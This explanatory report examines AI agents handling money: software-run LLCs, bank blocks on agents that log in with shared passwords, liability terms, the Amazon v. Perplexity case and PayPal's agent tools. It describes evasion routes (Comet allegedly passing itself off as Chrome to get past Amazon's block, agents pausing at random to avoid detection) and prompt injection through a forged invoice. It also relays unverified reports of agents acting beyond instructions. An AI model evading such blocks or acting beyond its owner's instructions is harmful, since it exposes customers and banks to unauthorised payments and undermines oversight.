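To test how much human involvement Delaware required, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation there. Its charter said that it would have no board of directors and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual report for 2016 that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. This counts against the view in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the managers of a corporation must be natural persons. But the test shows only that Delaware did not insist on a human manager, because LoPucki himself had set up the corporation and filed its report.

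The eight foreign jurisdictions that LoPucki examined were stricter. All of them required a company to have an owner from the start, though the owner could be another company. Five also required a human representative.

He thought the best way to detect algorithmic entities would be a law requiring every company to name the humans who own or control it. An algorithmic entity would then have to report that it had none, or lie. He did not expect Congress to pass such a law, and cited an estimate that a 2016 bill had a 1% chance of passing.

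Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From 2024, the act required most small companies to report to FinCEN the name, birth date, address and identity document number of each person who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, and it made the exemption permanent this August. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must now report. A Virginia LLC run by software would therefore have no federal ownership report to file, but it would have to either admit that software runs it or lie when it applied for a tax number or a bank account.

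### What a bank would ask of the company

Bayern listed "set up a bank account" among the things a memberless LLC could do, but he did not go through a bank's requirements. The company could easily meet some of them, since it has a name and a certificate from the state, and it could rent an office as its address.

The tax number is a harder problem because the application must name a human "responsible party" who ultimately owns or controls the company. The founder fits that description at the start but not after withdrawing, and the company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days. Tax rules also classify an LLC by its number of owners. By default, the tax authority taxes the owner of a single-owner company instead of the company itself, and it treats a company with two or more owners as a partnership. The rules have no category for a company with no owners. If companies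 A and B are each other's sole owner, the default rule passes A's tax to B and B's tax back to A, unless the companies elect to be taxed as corporations.

The bank must then identify who owns or controls the company. A company with no owner can still qualify for an account. A nonprofit corporation, for example, may have no shareholders or members, and the federal ownership rule requires banks to identify only the person in control of it. Ordinary charities hold bank accounts on this basis. But the rule requires a human in control, and a program cannot fill that role.

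The company could hire someone for the role. LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, who agree to follow instructions and to resign on request. Records from four tax havens listed two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each.

A company run by software might hire a nominee to be named to the bank as the person who controls or manages it. If the nominee has real authority over the company, the information given to the bank is true, but the software no longer has exclusive control. If she may only do what the software directs, it is doubtful that she controls or manages anything, and whoever certifies to the bank that she does may be making a false statement. Banks often ask to see the operating agreement, and one that leaves every decision to a program would give the bank reason to doubt the certification.

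A business account also needs an authorised signer, the person whose instructions the bank will follow. Banks usually want a company resolution naming this person, and they check her identity. Once authorised, she can empty the account. Bayern notes that a founder who stays on as the only member could rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits, but a signer could take the money without changing the agreement. The company would have a claim against her, but the software would have to notice the loss and hire a lawyer.

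An experiment that LoPucki recounts suggests that it is harder to open a bank account anonymously than to form a company anonymously. The political scientist J.C. Sharman emailed 54 firms in 22 countries that set up companies for clients. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 were willing to form a company without independent proof of his identity, but only two of those also offered an anonymous bank account. Sharman then set up a Nevada corporation whose founding papers did not mention him. It obtained an online account at one of the five largest US banks after he supplied a scan of his driving licence with an out-of-date address. The check was weak, but it still gave the bank a real person's name. Sharman published his results in 2011, seven years before US banks had to start identifying the people behind their company customers.

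Neither Bayern nor LoPucki describes a company that obtained a bank account after its last human had left. Scherer objected that nobody had combined a memberless company with control by software, and Bayern replied in 2019 with hypothetical examples. The closest documented tests are Sharman's companies and LoPucki's corporation, but a professor was behind each of them.

PayPal would not offer an easy way around these checks. Its terms would allow a memberless LLC to have an account, but PayPal asks for a taxpayer number, which is tied to the human responsible party.

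The scheme has its best chance if the founder opens the bank account first and leaves the company afterwards. When opening the account, the founder can truthfully tell the bank that they own the company, run it and sign for it. Their departure does not cancel the account, because the bank's customer is the company, which may still exist. The bank also does not automatically repeat its ownership check. The founder could leave the AI agent with working access to the account, but this would probably breach a contract term that requires the company to report changes of owner or signer.

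From then on, the account would be at risk whenever the bank needed a human to respond. A run of unusual payments, an expired card or a login code sent to the founder's old phone could each require one. A founder who came back to answer would be acting as the company's controller again. If nobody answered, the bank could restrict the account, or close it and send a cheque for the balance to the company's address. If the cheque went uncashed for long enough, usually a few years, the bank would have to hand the money to the state as unclaimed property.

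## Logging in as the customer: how it works, what bank terms say and why banks block it

The simplest way to let an AI agent use an existing bank account is to give it the username and password, so that it logs in as the customer. This is called credential sharing. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks and brokers announced that they were blocking AI agents that tried it. Access tokens are safer and have existed for years, but the ones US banks issue to outside apps mostly let software view an account, not pay from it.

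### What happens when an agent logs in

Suppose the bakery owner wants an AI agent to pay the $120 flour invoice through her bank's website. She can type her password into the agent's settings, but the company that runs the agent may then store it. She can instead log in herself and let the agent take over the browser. The company then need never see her password, but the agent can do almost anything the password would allow until the session ends.

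The agent works through a web browser, which may run on the owner's laptop or on the developer's servers. It opens the login page, finds the username and password boxes by reading the page's code or a screenshot, and fills them in. If the bank sends a one-time code, the agent can ask the owner for it, or read it in her inbox if it has access to her email. The bank's site then gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the browser for the rest of the visit. The agent can now open the bill-payment page, choose the supplier, enter $120 and submit the payment.

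Unless the bank notices something odd, it records an ordinary visit by the account owner. The agent could do almost anything she can on the site, such as paying $1,200 instead of $120, adding a new payee or changing her postal address. She told the agent to pay one bill, but the bank never receives that instruction.

To take back the agent's access, the customer has to change her password, which also cuts off any other program that uses it. She may have to end the agent's open session separately.

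### How an access token differs

A token lets an app connect to a customer's bank account without receiving her password. If the bakery owner connects a budgeting app, the app sends her to the bank's own login page, and the bank asks which accounts and what information the app may see. When she agrees, the bank issues the app a token, usually a long string of characters, which the app attaches to every request. The bank checks what the token permits and refuses anything else. Many apps connect through a data aggregator such as Plaid, a company that maintains links to thousands of banks so that each app doesn't have to build its own.

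| | Password | Access token |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly everything the customer can do online | Only what the bank has attached to the token, such as reading one account's balance |
| Expiry | Works until the customer or the bank changes it | Often expires within hours; the app can renew it while the customer's consent lasts |
| Revocation | The customer changes the password for everyone | The customer disconnects one app and the others keep working |
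| What the bank knows | Someone entered the right password | Which company is asking and what the customer agreed to share |

Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* cover a service in which the bank sends data to an outside company on the customer's instruction. The bank doesn't charge the customer for this service and may discontinue it at any time. The customer can turn sharing on and off in the bank's app.

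A bank could also issue a token that allows payments, for example up to $500 a month to three named suppliers. This would suit the bakery far better than a shared password, but large US banks rarely offer such tokens to ordinary customers. Even with read-only access, a company can pull money by ACH if the shared data include account and routing numbers and the customer has also given permission for the withdrawal.

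### From screen scraping to open banking

Software logged in as the customer long before AI agents existed. Wells Fargo launched the first online banking service in 1994, according to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, and within a few years companies such as Yodlee were collecting customers' passwords, logging in with a program and copying the balances off the page. Budgeting services such as Mint depended on this method, called screen scraping. A scraper followed a fixed script, so it broke when the bank redesigned a page, and it usually only read information. An AI agent can find a button that has moved, and it can act on the account as well as read it.

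Banks disliked scraping for much the same reasons they now give for blocking AI agents. Outside companies stored many of the banks' customers' passwords, and the programs' constant visits burdened the banks' websites. In 2015 several large US banks temporarily cut off or slowed some of these services. Over the following years, banks and aggregators signed contracts that replaced many of the passwords with tokens.

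Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to make account information available to consumers electronically, under rules written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. The CFPB published its rule in October 2024. It would have required banks to share data, free of charge and through a dedicated connection, with any app a customer properly authorised. Authorisation would have lapsed after a year unless renewed. The rule covered the information needed to start a payment, but it did not require banks to take payment instructions from apps.

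Banking groups sued as soon as the rule came out. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, first asked the court to strike the rule down and then decided to rewrite it. That August it asked for comments on who counts as a consumer's "representative" and whether banks may charge for data. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency had finished reconsidering it. The order removed the largest banks' 2026 compliance deadline and left the statutory right in place, but with no enforceable rule setting out its details.

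Banks have begun charging aggregators for customer data. JPMorgan told aggregators in July 2025 that they would have to pay, and by November it had signed agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of the requests it received. Aggregators pay these fees, but apps can pass the cost on to users through their prices. The fees could matter more for AI agents than for budgeting apps, because an agent that watches for incoming invoices might check a balance every hour. Charging for token access also gives developers a reason to log in with customers' passwords instead, which is free but riskier.

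### Telling the agent from the customer

When someone logs in, banks check the password and whether the device and its location are familiar. Some also measure how the visitor types and moves the mouse. An AI agent that runs on a developer's server is fairly easy to notice because the login comes from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre. If the agent runs in the customer's own browser, the bank sees the customer's usual laptop, home network and cookies.

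The agent may still type faster than a person would or never move the mouse. But a password manager fills in a login form instantly, and many blind customers navigate pages without a mouse, so blocking all such behavior would lock out people as well as agents. A developer could also program the agent to pause at random. Some agents identify themselves in the text that a browser sends with each request, but any program can copy or omit that text, so several companies are working on signed identities for agents.

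Even if the bank could detect that an AI agent entered a payment, it still wouldn't know whether the customer wanted that payment. Suppose the agent pays the flour supplier $1,200. The owner may have ordered ten times the usual amount before a holiday, or the agent may have misread the invoice. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, because the evidence of what she wanted is in her conversation with the agent.

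In October, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, described a bank executive whose bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, and to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had got in some other way. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, blames part of the difficulty on ageing systems that check identity only at login, and on rules that limit how freely banks can share signs of fraud. A login check is particularly weak when the customer logs in and then hands the browser to an agent, because it was the customer who passed the check.

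A commentary in Digital Transactions argues that customers and their agents have different risk profiles and "almost certainly different liability profiles too". If so, a bank that cannot tell a customer from an agent cannot judge how much risk it is carrying, which helps explain why banks chose broad bans.

### What banks did in October 2026

In September, Meta launched Muse, an AI personal assistant. Over the next few weeks, several large firms told investors or reporters that they would keep such agents out of customer accounts. The table relies mainly on two trade-press articles, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) and *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The information on Morgan Stanley comes from Mills.

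| Firm | What it said on the record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that outside agents may not operate in customer accounts; a spokeswoman said the bank blocks those acting for retail customers | The bank is building its own tools |
| Bank of America | It said on October 14 that it limits agents' access to consumer deposits until it has worked out who is liable for their payments | It is working with agent developers and wants a human to approve money leaving an account |
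| Citi | Outside agents may not log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its platforms | Read-only access through certain data-sharing companies |
| Charles Schwab | Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on October 15 and 28 that it blocks agents that log in for clients | Approved connections, which cannot move money |
| Morgan Stanley | A spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" | Unnamed sources told Axios that it had begun blocking outside agents |

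Mills lists Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, though its public position is milder than the others'. Its new terms reserve a right to block AI tools but do not ban them.

Schwab gave the most detail. Wurster told financial advisers on October 28 that the firm might see a particular AI agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week, and that it blocked each attempt. He had already named Muse on Bloomberg TV, where he put the weekly total in the dozens, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). These numbers are tiny for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster takes them as a sign that few clients want to give an agent their credentials. They could also mean that Schwab recognises only the agents that are easiest to spot.

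PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) gives a different impression of demand. It found that 37% of the people it classes as "AI power users" rely on AI more than on any other tool to run their finances. But power users are by definition the keenest customers, and someone can use a chatbot to manage a budget without giving it a password. The two findings could both be true if many people ask AI about money but very few let it log in.

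Schwab is also testing an approved way for traders to connect one AI model to the firm through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI agents call outside tools. Schwab controls the login and bars the model from moving clients' funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*. Wurster says a growing number of clients already trade through AI models. The broker Robinhood has gone further by letting customers, since May, connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without a human approving each trade or purchase.

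Mills's anonymous sources said that banks had found unauthorised AI agents operating inside customer accounts. In most of these cases, the customer had willingly given the agent a login, which is against most banks' rules but is not a break-in. The sources also described agents that telephoned call centres or appeared to take steps nobody had asked for.

That second claim is hard to assess. The sources gave no count and no example that an outsider could check. The same article reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, which would make it hard for them to identify activity that she didn't direct. For example, an agent told to "get this late fee refunded" might well phone the bank, and the staff who answered would have no way of knowing about the instruction.

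The word "rogue" is also ambiguous. Wurster uses it for agents that log in on a client's behalf, including those the client invited, although it ordinarily suggests software that has escaped its owner's control. Morgan Stanley's denial could be true in either sense even if it blocks agents as reported, because an agent stopped at the login page never gets onto the platform.

### How Wells Fargo's terms treat humans and AI agents

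Bank contracts have long covered people who act for a customer. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, effective May 21, 2026, lets a customer appoint an "Authorized Representative", meaning a person with authority to act on the account. One kind, called a Delegate, gets access through the bank's online tools. Each representative must enrol separately, with their own username and password. The customer can let some representatives view the account and others make transactions.

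An AI agent cannot enrol in this arrangement because it is not a person. The arrangement would otherwise suit an agent well, since the bank would know who was logging in and could enforce the limits. The bakery owner might try to get round the restriction by appointing her assistant as a view-only Delegate and giving his login to the agent, which could then read the balance and do little else. Even so, she would be breaking the agreement, which requires her to make sure that he keeps his password confidential.

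The customer bears most of the risk of what a human representative does. Transactions a Delegate makes count as authorised by the customer, "including those you did not want or intend", and she is solely responsible for them unless the law prohibits it. If the assistant pays the wrong supplier, the bakery itself has to recover the money.

The May agreement already let customers pay bills through Quicken, QuickBooks and other programs that the bank had chosen. The bank's payment guarantee didn't cover those payments, so customers carried more of the risk.

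Wells Fargo's updated Online Access Agreement took effect on November 24. In its customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank explains that requests from a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The customer must manage the tool's access, and the bank may restrict or block it.

The new section is more definite than the summary, which used "may", judging by the passages quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank treats an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and does not have to verify them further. The section also defines an AI agent broadly, including software that takes "non-autonomous" action for someone, so a bookkeeping script that makes the same transfer every Friday might count.

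| | Human representative (May 2026) | AI agent (from November 24, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Own login | Yes, each person enrols | The bank may require the customer to register the agent |
| Limits set at the bank | View only, or view and transact | The customer must keep the agent within its authority |
| Unwanted transactions | Count as authorised by the customer | Count as initiated and authorised by the customer |
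| Ending access | Ends once the bank has had a reasonable chance to act on notice | The customer must revoke access, tell the bank and keep evidence |
| Bank's power to refuse | May end a Delegate's access at its sole discretion | May restrict or block certain AI tools |

Customers already answered for a human representative's mistakes, so the two columns differ less on liability than headlines about the new terms suggest. But customers who use an AI agent don't get the bank's help in preventing mistakes. Wells Fargo doesn't promise to give the agent its own login or enforce a spending limit, and Faisal quotes the bank as stating that it does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities". That disclaimer concerns what the bank owes its customer, but the bank must still watch transactions for signs of crime under anti-money-laundering rules.

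An ordinary customer is most likely to make a mistake when revoking an agent's access. Suppose the bakery owner disconnects her agent on Monday but doesn't tell the bank, and on Wednesday the agent uses a session that was still open to pay $400 to a supplier she has dropped. Under the new terms she is responsible for the payment because she hadn't notified the bank. Even if she had, the bank could ask her to prove that she had revoked the agent's access, so she would be wise to keep a screenshot and a copy of her message.

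The terms also cover an agent that acts on manipulated information. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a thief and the agent follows them, the contract treats the payment as the owner's. But the clause applies "subject to applicable law or regulation", and federal rules prevent contracts from shifting some losses to consumers. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) therefore overstates customers' liability under the banks' new terms by calling them "fully liable". How much of the wording courts would enforce is a separate question, and California is examining whether such terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

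### Citi, PNC and Citizens

Citi changed its online terms in the same month. If a customer gives an outside AI agent access to an account, the bank treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). PNC and Citizens have revised their terms too, according to the same article. JPMorgan and Bank of America have also told customers that they are responsible for what agents do with their logins, Faisal writes.

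Citi says that it doesn't let outside agents log in and won't deal with them as the customer's representative, yet its version of the clause holds the customer responsible for what an agent does. The two positions are consistent if the ban is imperfect, because the clause then covers agents that get through by looking like the customer. The customer therefore pays for the bank's failure to detect the agent as well as for her own decision to share the password.

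The comparison with a human representative is also weaker when an agent is hacked. A customer who appoints a dishonest assistant has at least chosen that person, but a customer whose agent is hacked didn't choose the hacker and usually can't inspect the agent's security. The bank would reply that it can't inspect the agent's security either, and that the customer chose to use the agent.

### Security or cheap deposits

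Banks give security as their reason for blocking agents. Dimon cited it when he announced JPMorgan's ban, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). The argument is serious because a shared password opens the whole account, and a company that stores thousands of passwords is an attractive target for thieves. An attacker can also plant text that makes a trusted agent follow the attacker's instructions and act against its owner, which is called prompt injection. If the agent then sends an instant payment, nobody can reverse it.

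Critics suspect that banks also block AI agents to keep customers' money in accounts that pay almost no interest. Many customers leave money in these accounts, and an agent could move it somewhere better without being reminded. Apollo's chief economist, whose report Albu summarises, compared the average rate on US checking accounts, 0.1%, with the 3.3% to 5% that an agent could find elsewhere. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year at the average rate and would earn $400 at 4%.

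JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Shares in Schwab and another broker, LPL Financial, fell by more than 6% in one session because investors feared the threat from Muse.

There is evidence for the suspicion beyond motive. US lenders have told regulators that agents could drain idle deposits, so the banks had the issue in mind when they imposed the restrictions. JPMorgan is also developing Smart Cash, a product to sweep customers' money, according to PYMNTS, and Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that large banks are tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants. A customer may end up with an agent that will find her a better rate only among her own bank's products.

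Banks respond that cheap deposits fund loans, so a sudden outflow could raise the price of borrowing for everyone or leave some banks short of funds. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. The concern about consumer protection also predates Muse. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* grew out of a symposium that the trade group held in fall 2025, about a year before Meta's launch.

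The lending argument is weaker than it sounds as a reason to block agents. If the economy benefits when inattentive customers accept low rates on checking accounts, that is a reason to regulate deposits openly. It doesn't justify stopping a customer's software from doing what she could do herself in five minutes. The timing of the symposium is better evidence for the banks, but it shows only that security was one of their concerns.

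Schwab lets AI models trade for some clients but not move their money. This policy could be meant to keep deposits at the firm or to protect clients from losses. Restricting only transfers is enough to keep deposits. A firm that cared only about clients' losses might restrict trades too, since a bad trade can cost a client as much as a bad transfer. But it could also restrict only transfers, because a thief who persuades an agent to make a transfer gets the money, whereas after a bad trade, what remains is still in the client's account.

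A better test would be a transfer that carries little risk of theft but takes a deposit away from the bank. For example, an agent could ask to move $5,000 to the customer's own savings account at another insured bank, and the customer could approve it on her phone. Bank of America's stated position that a human should approve money leaving an account seems to allow this. If banks still refused such transfers after building safe ways for agents to request them, security would no longer be a convincing explanation. For now, security justifies refusing shared passwords but is a much weaker reason not to offer tokens with narrow payment limits.

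### When the customer agrees and the platform refuses

The leading test of whether customers can let whomever they like into their accounts is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block Comet, then sued in federal court in California in November 2025. It alleges that Perplexity passed Comet off as an ordinary Chrome browser and altered the software to get around the block. Its main claims rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California statute.

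Perplexity argued that a user's assistant has the same permission as the user, and compared Comet to a human helper. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its ads. The accusation resembles the complaint about banks and deposits.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon would probably show that Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and later that month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, so the case has not settled whether the user's permission is enough, even for Amazon.

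The judge could rely on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, a company used people's Facebook logins, with their consent, to collect their data and send messages. Facebook sent the company a letter demanding that it stop and then blocked it, but the company carried on. The court held that the users' consent was no longer enough after the letter. It compared the company to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but still can't enter the bank if the bank has thrown him out for carrying a shotgun.

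In the same decision, the court said that breaking a website's terms of use cannot by itself create liability under the federal act, so a clause in a bank's online agreement would probably not make an agent's login unlawful access. The bank would be in a position much closer to Facebook's if it wrote directly to the agent's developer and then put up a technical block that the developer evaded.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may help developers. The Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and said access depends on whether the gates are "up or down". A developer can argue that the customer's password gives the agent access. But the officer's access came from his own employer, not from a customer, and the court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contract terms do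 too.

The cases so far concern companies that operate an agent for many users. The outcome is less clear if the bakery owner downloads a free AI model, runs it on her laptop and has it log in to her bank. The bank would have no company to write to, and it would be natural to describe her as the person using the website. The bank could still close her account or hold her to its terms, but it would find it hard to argue that she had broken into her own account.

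Bank customers, unlike Amazon's, also have a statutory right to their data under section 1033. If a company running an AI agent counts as a consumer's "representative", a bank would have trouble refusing the agent all access to her balances and transactions. The right covers only information, so it wouldn't oblige the bank to pay the flour supplier on the agent's instructions. It also applies only to consumers, so it wouldn't cover the bakery's business account.

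Since 2018, EU rules have let customers order payments from their bank account through a licensed outside company, and the bank generally cannot refuse to deal with that company without a good reason. The customer normally has to confirm each payment with a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a code. An agent's developer would need the licence or a partner that has one. These rules would not help an agent that merely typed in the customer's password.

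## PayPal: the tools it gives AI agents and the terms that limit them

PayPal has official tools that connect AI agents to its payment system, so a business's agent doesn't need the owner's password. Most of these tools help a business collect money. An agent shopping for a consumer can usually go only as far as a PayPal page, where the consumer logs in and approves the payment.

### The agent toolkit and the MCP server

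In April 2025 PayPal released an agent toolkit and a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The toolkit is a library of ready-made functions for developers writing their own agents. The MCP server provides much the same functions to an existing AI application, such as a chatbot. In PayPal's hosted version of the server, the business owner logs in to PayPal and approves the connection, and the application receives an access token.

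Suppose the bakery also sells bread to cafés, and the owner tells her agent to bill one of them for 50 loaves at $4 each. The AI model picks the function for creating an invoice and fills in the café's email address, the item, the quantity and the price. The toolkit passes these details to PayPal, which creates a $200 invoice, and the agent then calls a second function to send it.

The developer guide, PayPal's *Agent toolkit*, lists 28 functions. They differ in whether money can move and whose approval it takes.

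| Functions | Where money can go | Who must approve each use |
|---|---|---|
| Create, send, cancel and chase invoices | To the business, if the customer pays | The customer |
| Create an order and capture the payment | To the business | The buyer |
| Set up, change and cancel subscriptions | To the business, repeatedly | The subscriber, at the start |
| Refund a payment | Out of the business | Nobody |
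| Read disputes and accept a buyer's claim | Out of the business | Nobody |
| Manage products, track parcels, list transactions | Nowhere | Nobody |

An agent that only collects money for a business can still lose some of it through a mistaken refund. If the agent leaves out the amount when it calls the refund function, PayPal refunds the whole payment. A café that paid $200 and is owed $8 for two missing loaves would get back all $200, and PayPal would keep the fee it charged the business on the original sale.

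The developer can prevent this by switching individual functions on or off. PayPal's sample code switches on three, which create an order, look it up and capture the payment. The bakery could do the same and leave refunds to a human. But the switches don't set a maximum amount, so an agent that can refund $8 can also refund $800. They also work inside the bakery's own software, so a thief who copied the bakery's PayPal credentials could write a program without them.

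Another setting sends every request to the sandbox, a test environment with invented accounts and money. The sandbox has its own credentials, so a developer must supply live credentials and change the setting before an agent can access real money. PayPal also warns developers never to put card numbers or passwords in an agent's instructions, and says the toolkit will reject them.

In its overview of these tools, PayPal advises businesses to keep human oversight "where personal judgment matters most", but one of its examples is an agent that handles returns and processes refunds.

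None of the 28 functions sends money to a supplier, so the toolkit alone could not pay the bakery's $120 flour invoice. PayPal's separate Payouts service lets an approved business send money to many recipients through software. A developer could connect an agent to Payouts, and the agent could then spend the bakery's balance without a human approving each payment.

The owner can also pay the invoice herself with PayPal's Send Money feature. Since September 1, the feature has worked for business payments even if the supplier has no PayPal account, according to a comparison of two versions of PayPal's contract, *User Agreement* (2026). PayPal handles such a payment through a separate bill-payment service, and the bakery pays the fee.

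### One payment from order to capture

Suppose a café orders $200 of bread through the bakery's website, where an AI agent handles sales. The payment has four steps.

1. **Credentials.** The bakery's owner opens a business account and gets a client ID and a secret from PayPal, which work like a username and password for software. The agent's program exchanges them for an access token that lasts a few hours. The token identifies the bakery, whether a human, a script or an AI model made the request.
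2. **Order.** The agent creates an order with the items, prices and currency. No money moves yet. PayPal returns an order number and a link for the buyer.
3. **Approval.** Someone at the café follows the link, logs in to PayPal, chooses a card, bank account or balance, and presses a button to approve the payment.
4. **Capture.** The agent asks PayPal to take the money. PayPal charges the café and credits the bakery.

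The toolkit's name for the capture function is "pay_order", which sounds like spending, although the function collects money for the seller.

PayPal's sample code tells the AI model to capture a payment only after the user has approved it. Even if the model ignores that instruction, PayPal separately checks the order's status and refuses to capture payment for an order the buyer hasn't approved.

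Under the user agreement of June 29, PayPal may charge a different amount from the one the buyer approved if the transaction changes after checkout, for example because the buyer adds a product or faster delivery. Some sellers may take up to 30 days to complete a payment, and the buyer's approval remains valid during that time.

### When the buyer has saved a payment method

Under an automatic payment agreement, the buyer logs in and agrees once, and PayPal gives the seller a token that stands for the saved payment method. When the café next orders bread, the bakery's program includes this token in the order, and PayPal can take the money without sending anyone to an approval page.

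The café could then have an AI agent order bread when stocks run low, and the bakery's agent could accept the order and charge for it with no human involved. But the café gave its permission to the bakery, not to its own agent, so its agent cannot use the saved payment method at another shop. The café's financial risk therefore depends mainly on which sellers it has approved.

The toolkit, as documented, doesn't fully support this arrangement because its function for creating an order takes only a list of items and a currency, not a saved payment method. A developer would have to write another function that calls PayPal's payment system directly.

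A seller must get the buyer's prior authorisation for the amount, frequency and duration of recurring payments. If the payments vary, the buyer is entitled to 10 days' notice of the amount and date, but can choose to be notified only when the amount falls outside an agreed range. A consumer can stop a recurring payment by cancelling at least three business days before it is due. These rules suit regular, predictable orders better than frequent, varied purchases by an agent.

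A saved payment method can also draw on more money than the buyer expects. Suppose the café keeps $50 in its PayPal balance and chooses the balance to pay the bakery. If a bill comes to $200, PayPal can take the $50 and charge the other $150 to a linked bank account or card, so keeping a small balance doesn't limit spending.

### Agents that spend a consumer's money

PayPal has no general way for a consumer to give an AI agent a token that can spend her balance wherever the agent chooses. PayPal's separate balance terms allow her to use the balance only through her personal account or a PayPal debit card. Its services for shopping agents are designed for sellers, AI companies and the checkout page.

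PayPal announced two of its tools for AI agents on October 28, 2025. Store Sync makes a merchant's products visible on AI platforms, and "agent ready" lets the merchant accept PayPal payments from shoppers who use those platforms. In the announcement, PayPal (2025) said the merchant would remain the "merchant of record", the seller responsible for the transaction. PayPal planned to release agent ready in early 2026. It now tells merchants who already accept PayPal that they are agent ready under their standard agreement.

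PayPal also states on its *AI Agent Ready* product page that its buyer and seller protections extend to eligible purchases made through agents. This helps a shopper whose parcel never arrives, but probably not one whose agent ordered the wrong mixer, because the seller delivered what the agent bought.

PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (September 16, 2026) describes how an AI agent and a buyer share the steps of a purchase. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer agents defined actions, such as adding an item to the cart, so that they don't have to work out how to use the page from its appearance. On a participating merchant's site, the agent can search, fill the cart and start the checkout. The buyer then signs in to PayPal, chooses how to pay and approves the transaction.

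PayPal tested WebMCP by having an AI assistant buy a gift card from a test shop. The assistant needed three structured actions, compared with more than 30 steps on the ordinary page. The median purchase took about half as long, and running the AI model cost about 4.6 times less. PayPal calls the test small and the results directional. They show that an agent can reach the checkout more cheaply, which is useful to merchants, but they don't measure how often it chooses the right product.

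FX News Group's *PayPal to adopt Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an agreement with OpenAI to put PayPal's wallet into Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside a ChatGPT chat. PayPal would also process card payments there, and small businesses' products would become available in 2026. PayPal's September post covers a different route, through WebMCP in the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app, so it does not show that the Instant Checkout plan went ahead in full.

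| Service | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent toolkit and MCP server | Let an agent run parts of a business's account | Available since April 2025 |
| Agent ready | Lets merchants take PayPal on participating AI platforms | On offer to merchants that accept PayPal |
| Perplexity | Lets shoppers buy with PayPal inside the AI search service | Launched in November 2025 |
| ChatGPT Instant Checkout | Would add PayPal's wallet and card processing | Announced in October 2025 for the following year |
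| WebMCP checkout | Lets an agent fill a cart and start the checkout | Optional since September 2026, for Store Sync merchants only |
| Meta's Muse | Lets Muse users check out at PayPal merchants | Partnership announced September 22, 2026 |
| Virtual cards for agentic commerce | A new type of payment | Terms took effect November 23, 2026 |

PayPal completes purchases inside Perplexity's own interface, and it offered first-time buyers half their money back, up to $50 (PayPal, 2025). The offer suggests that PayPal expected to have to persuade people to try the service. Almost a year later, PYMNTS's *PayPal Advances AI Plans as BNPL Payment Volume Rises 25%* (2026) still described PayPal as preparing for AI-driven purchases.

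The Muse agreement, which PYMNTS reported in *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026), came a few weeks before Schwab named Muse among the agents it was blocking. The companies probably differ partly because PayPal charges sellers a fee on purchases and so gains when an agent buys more, whereas banks and brokers risk losing low-interest deposits. The access also differs, because an approved checkout doesn't give Muse unrestricted use of a customer's account.

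PayPal's newest tool for AI agents is the virtual card, which PYMNTS describes in *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A card number made for one purchase could let a shopping agent pay without access to the buyer's real card or PayPal password.

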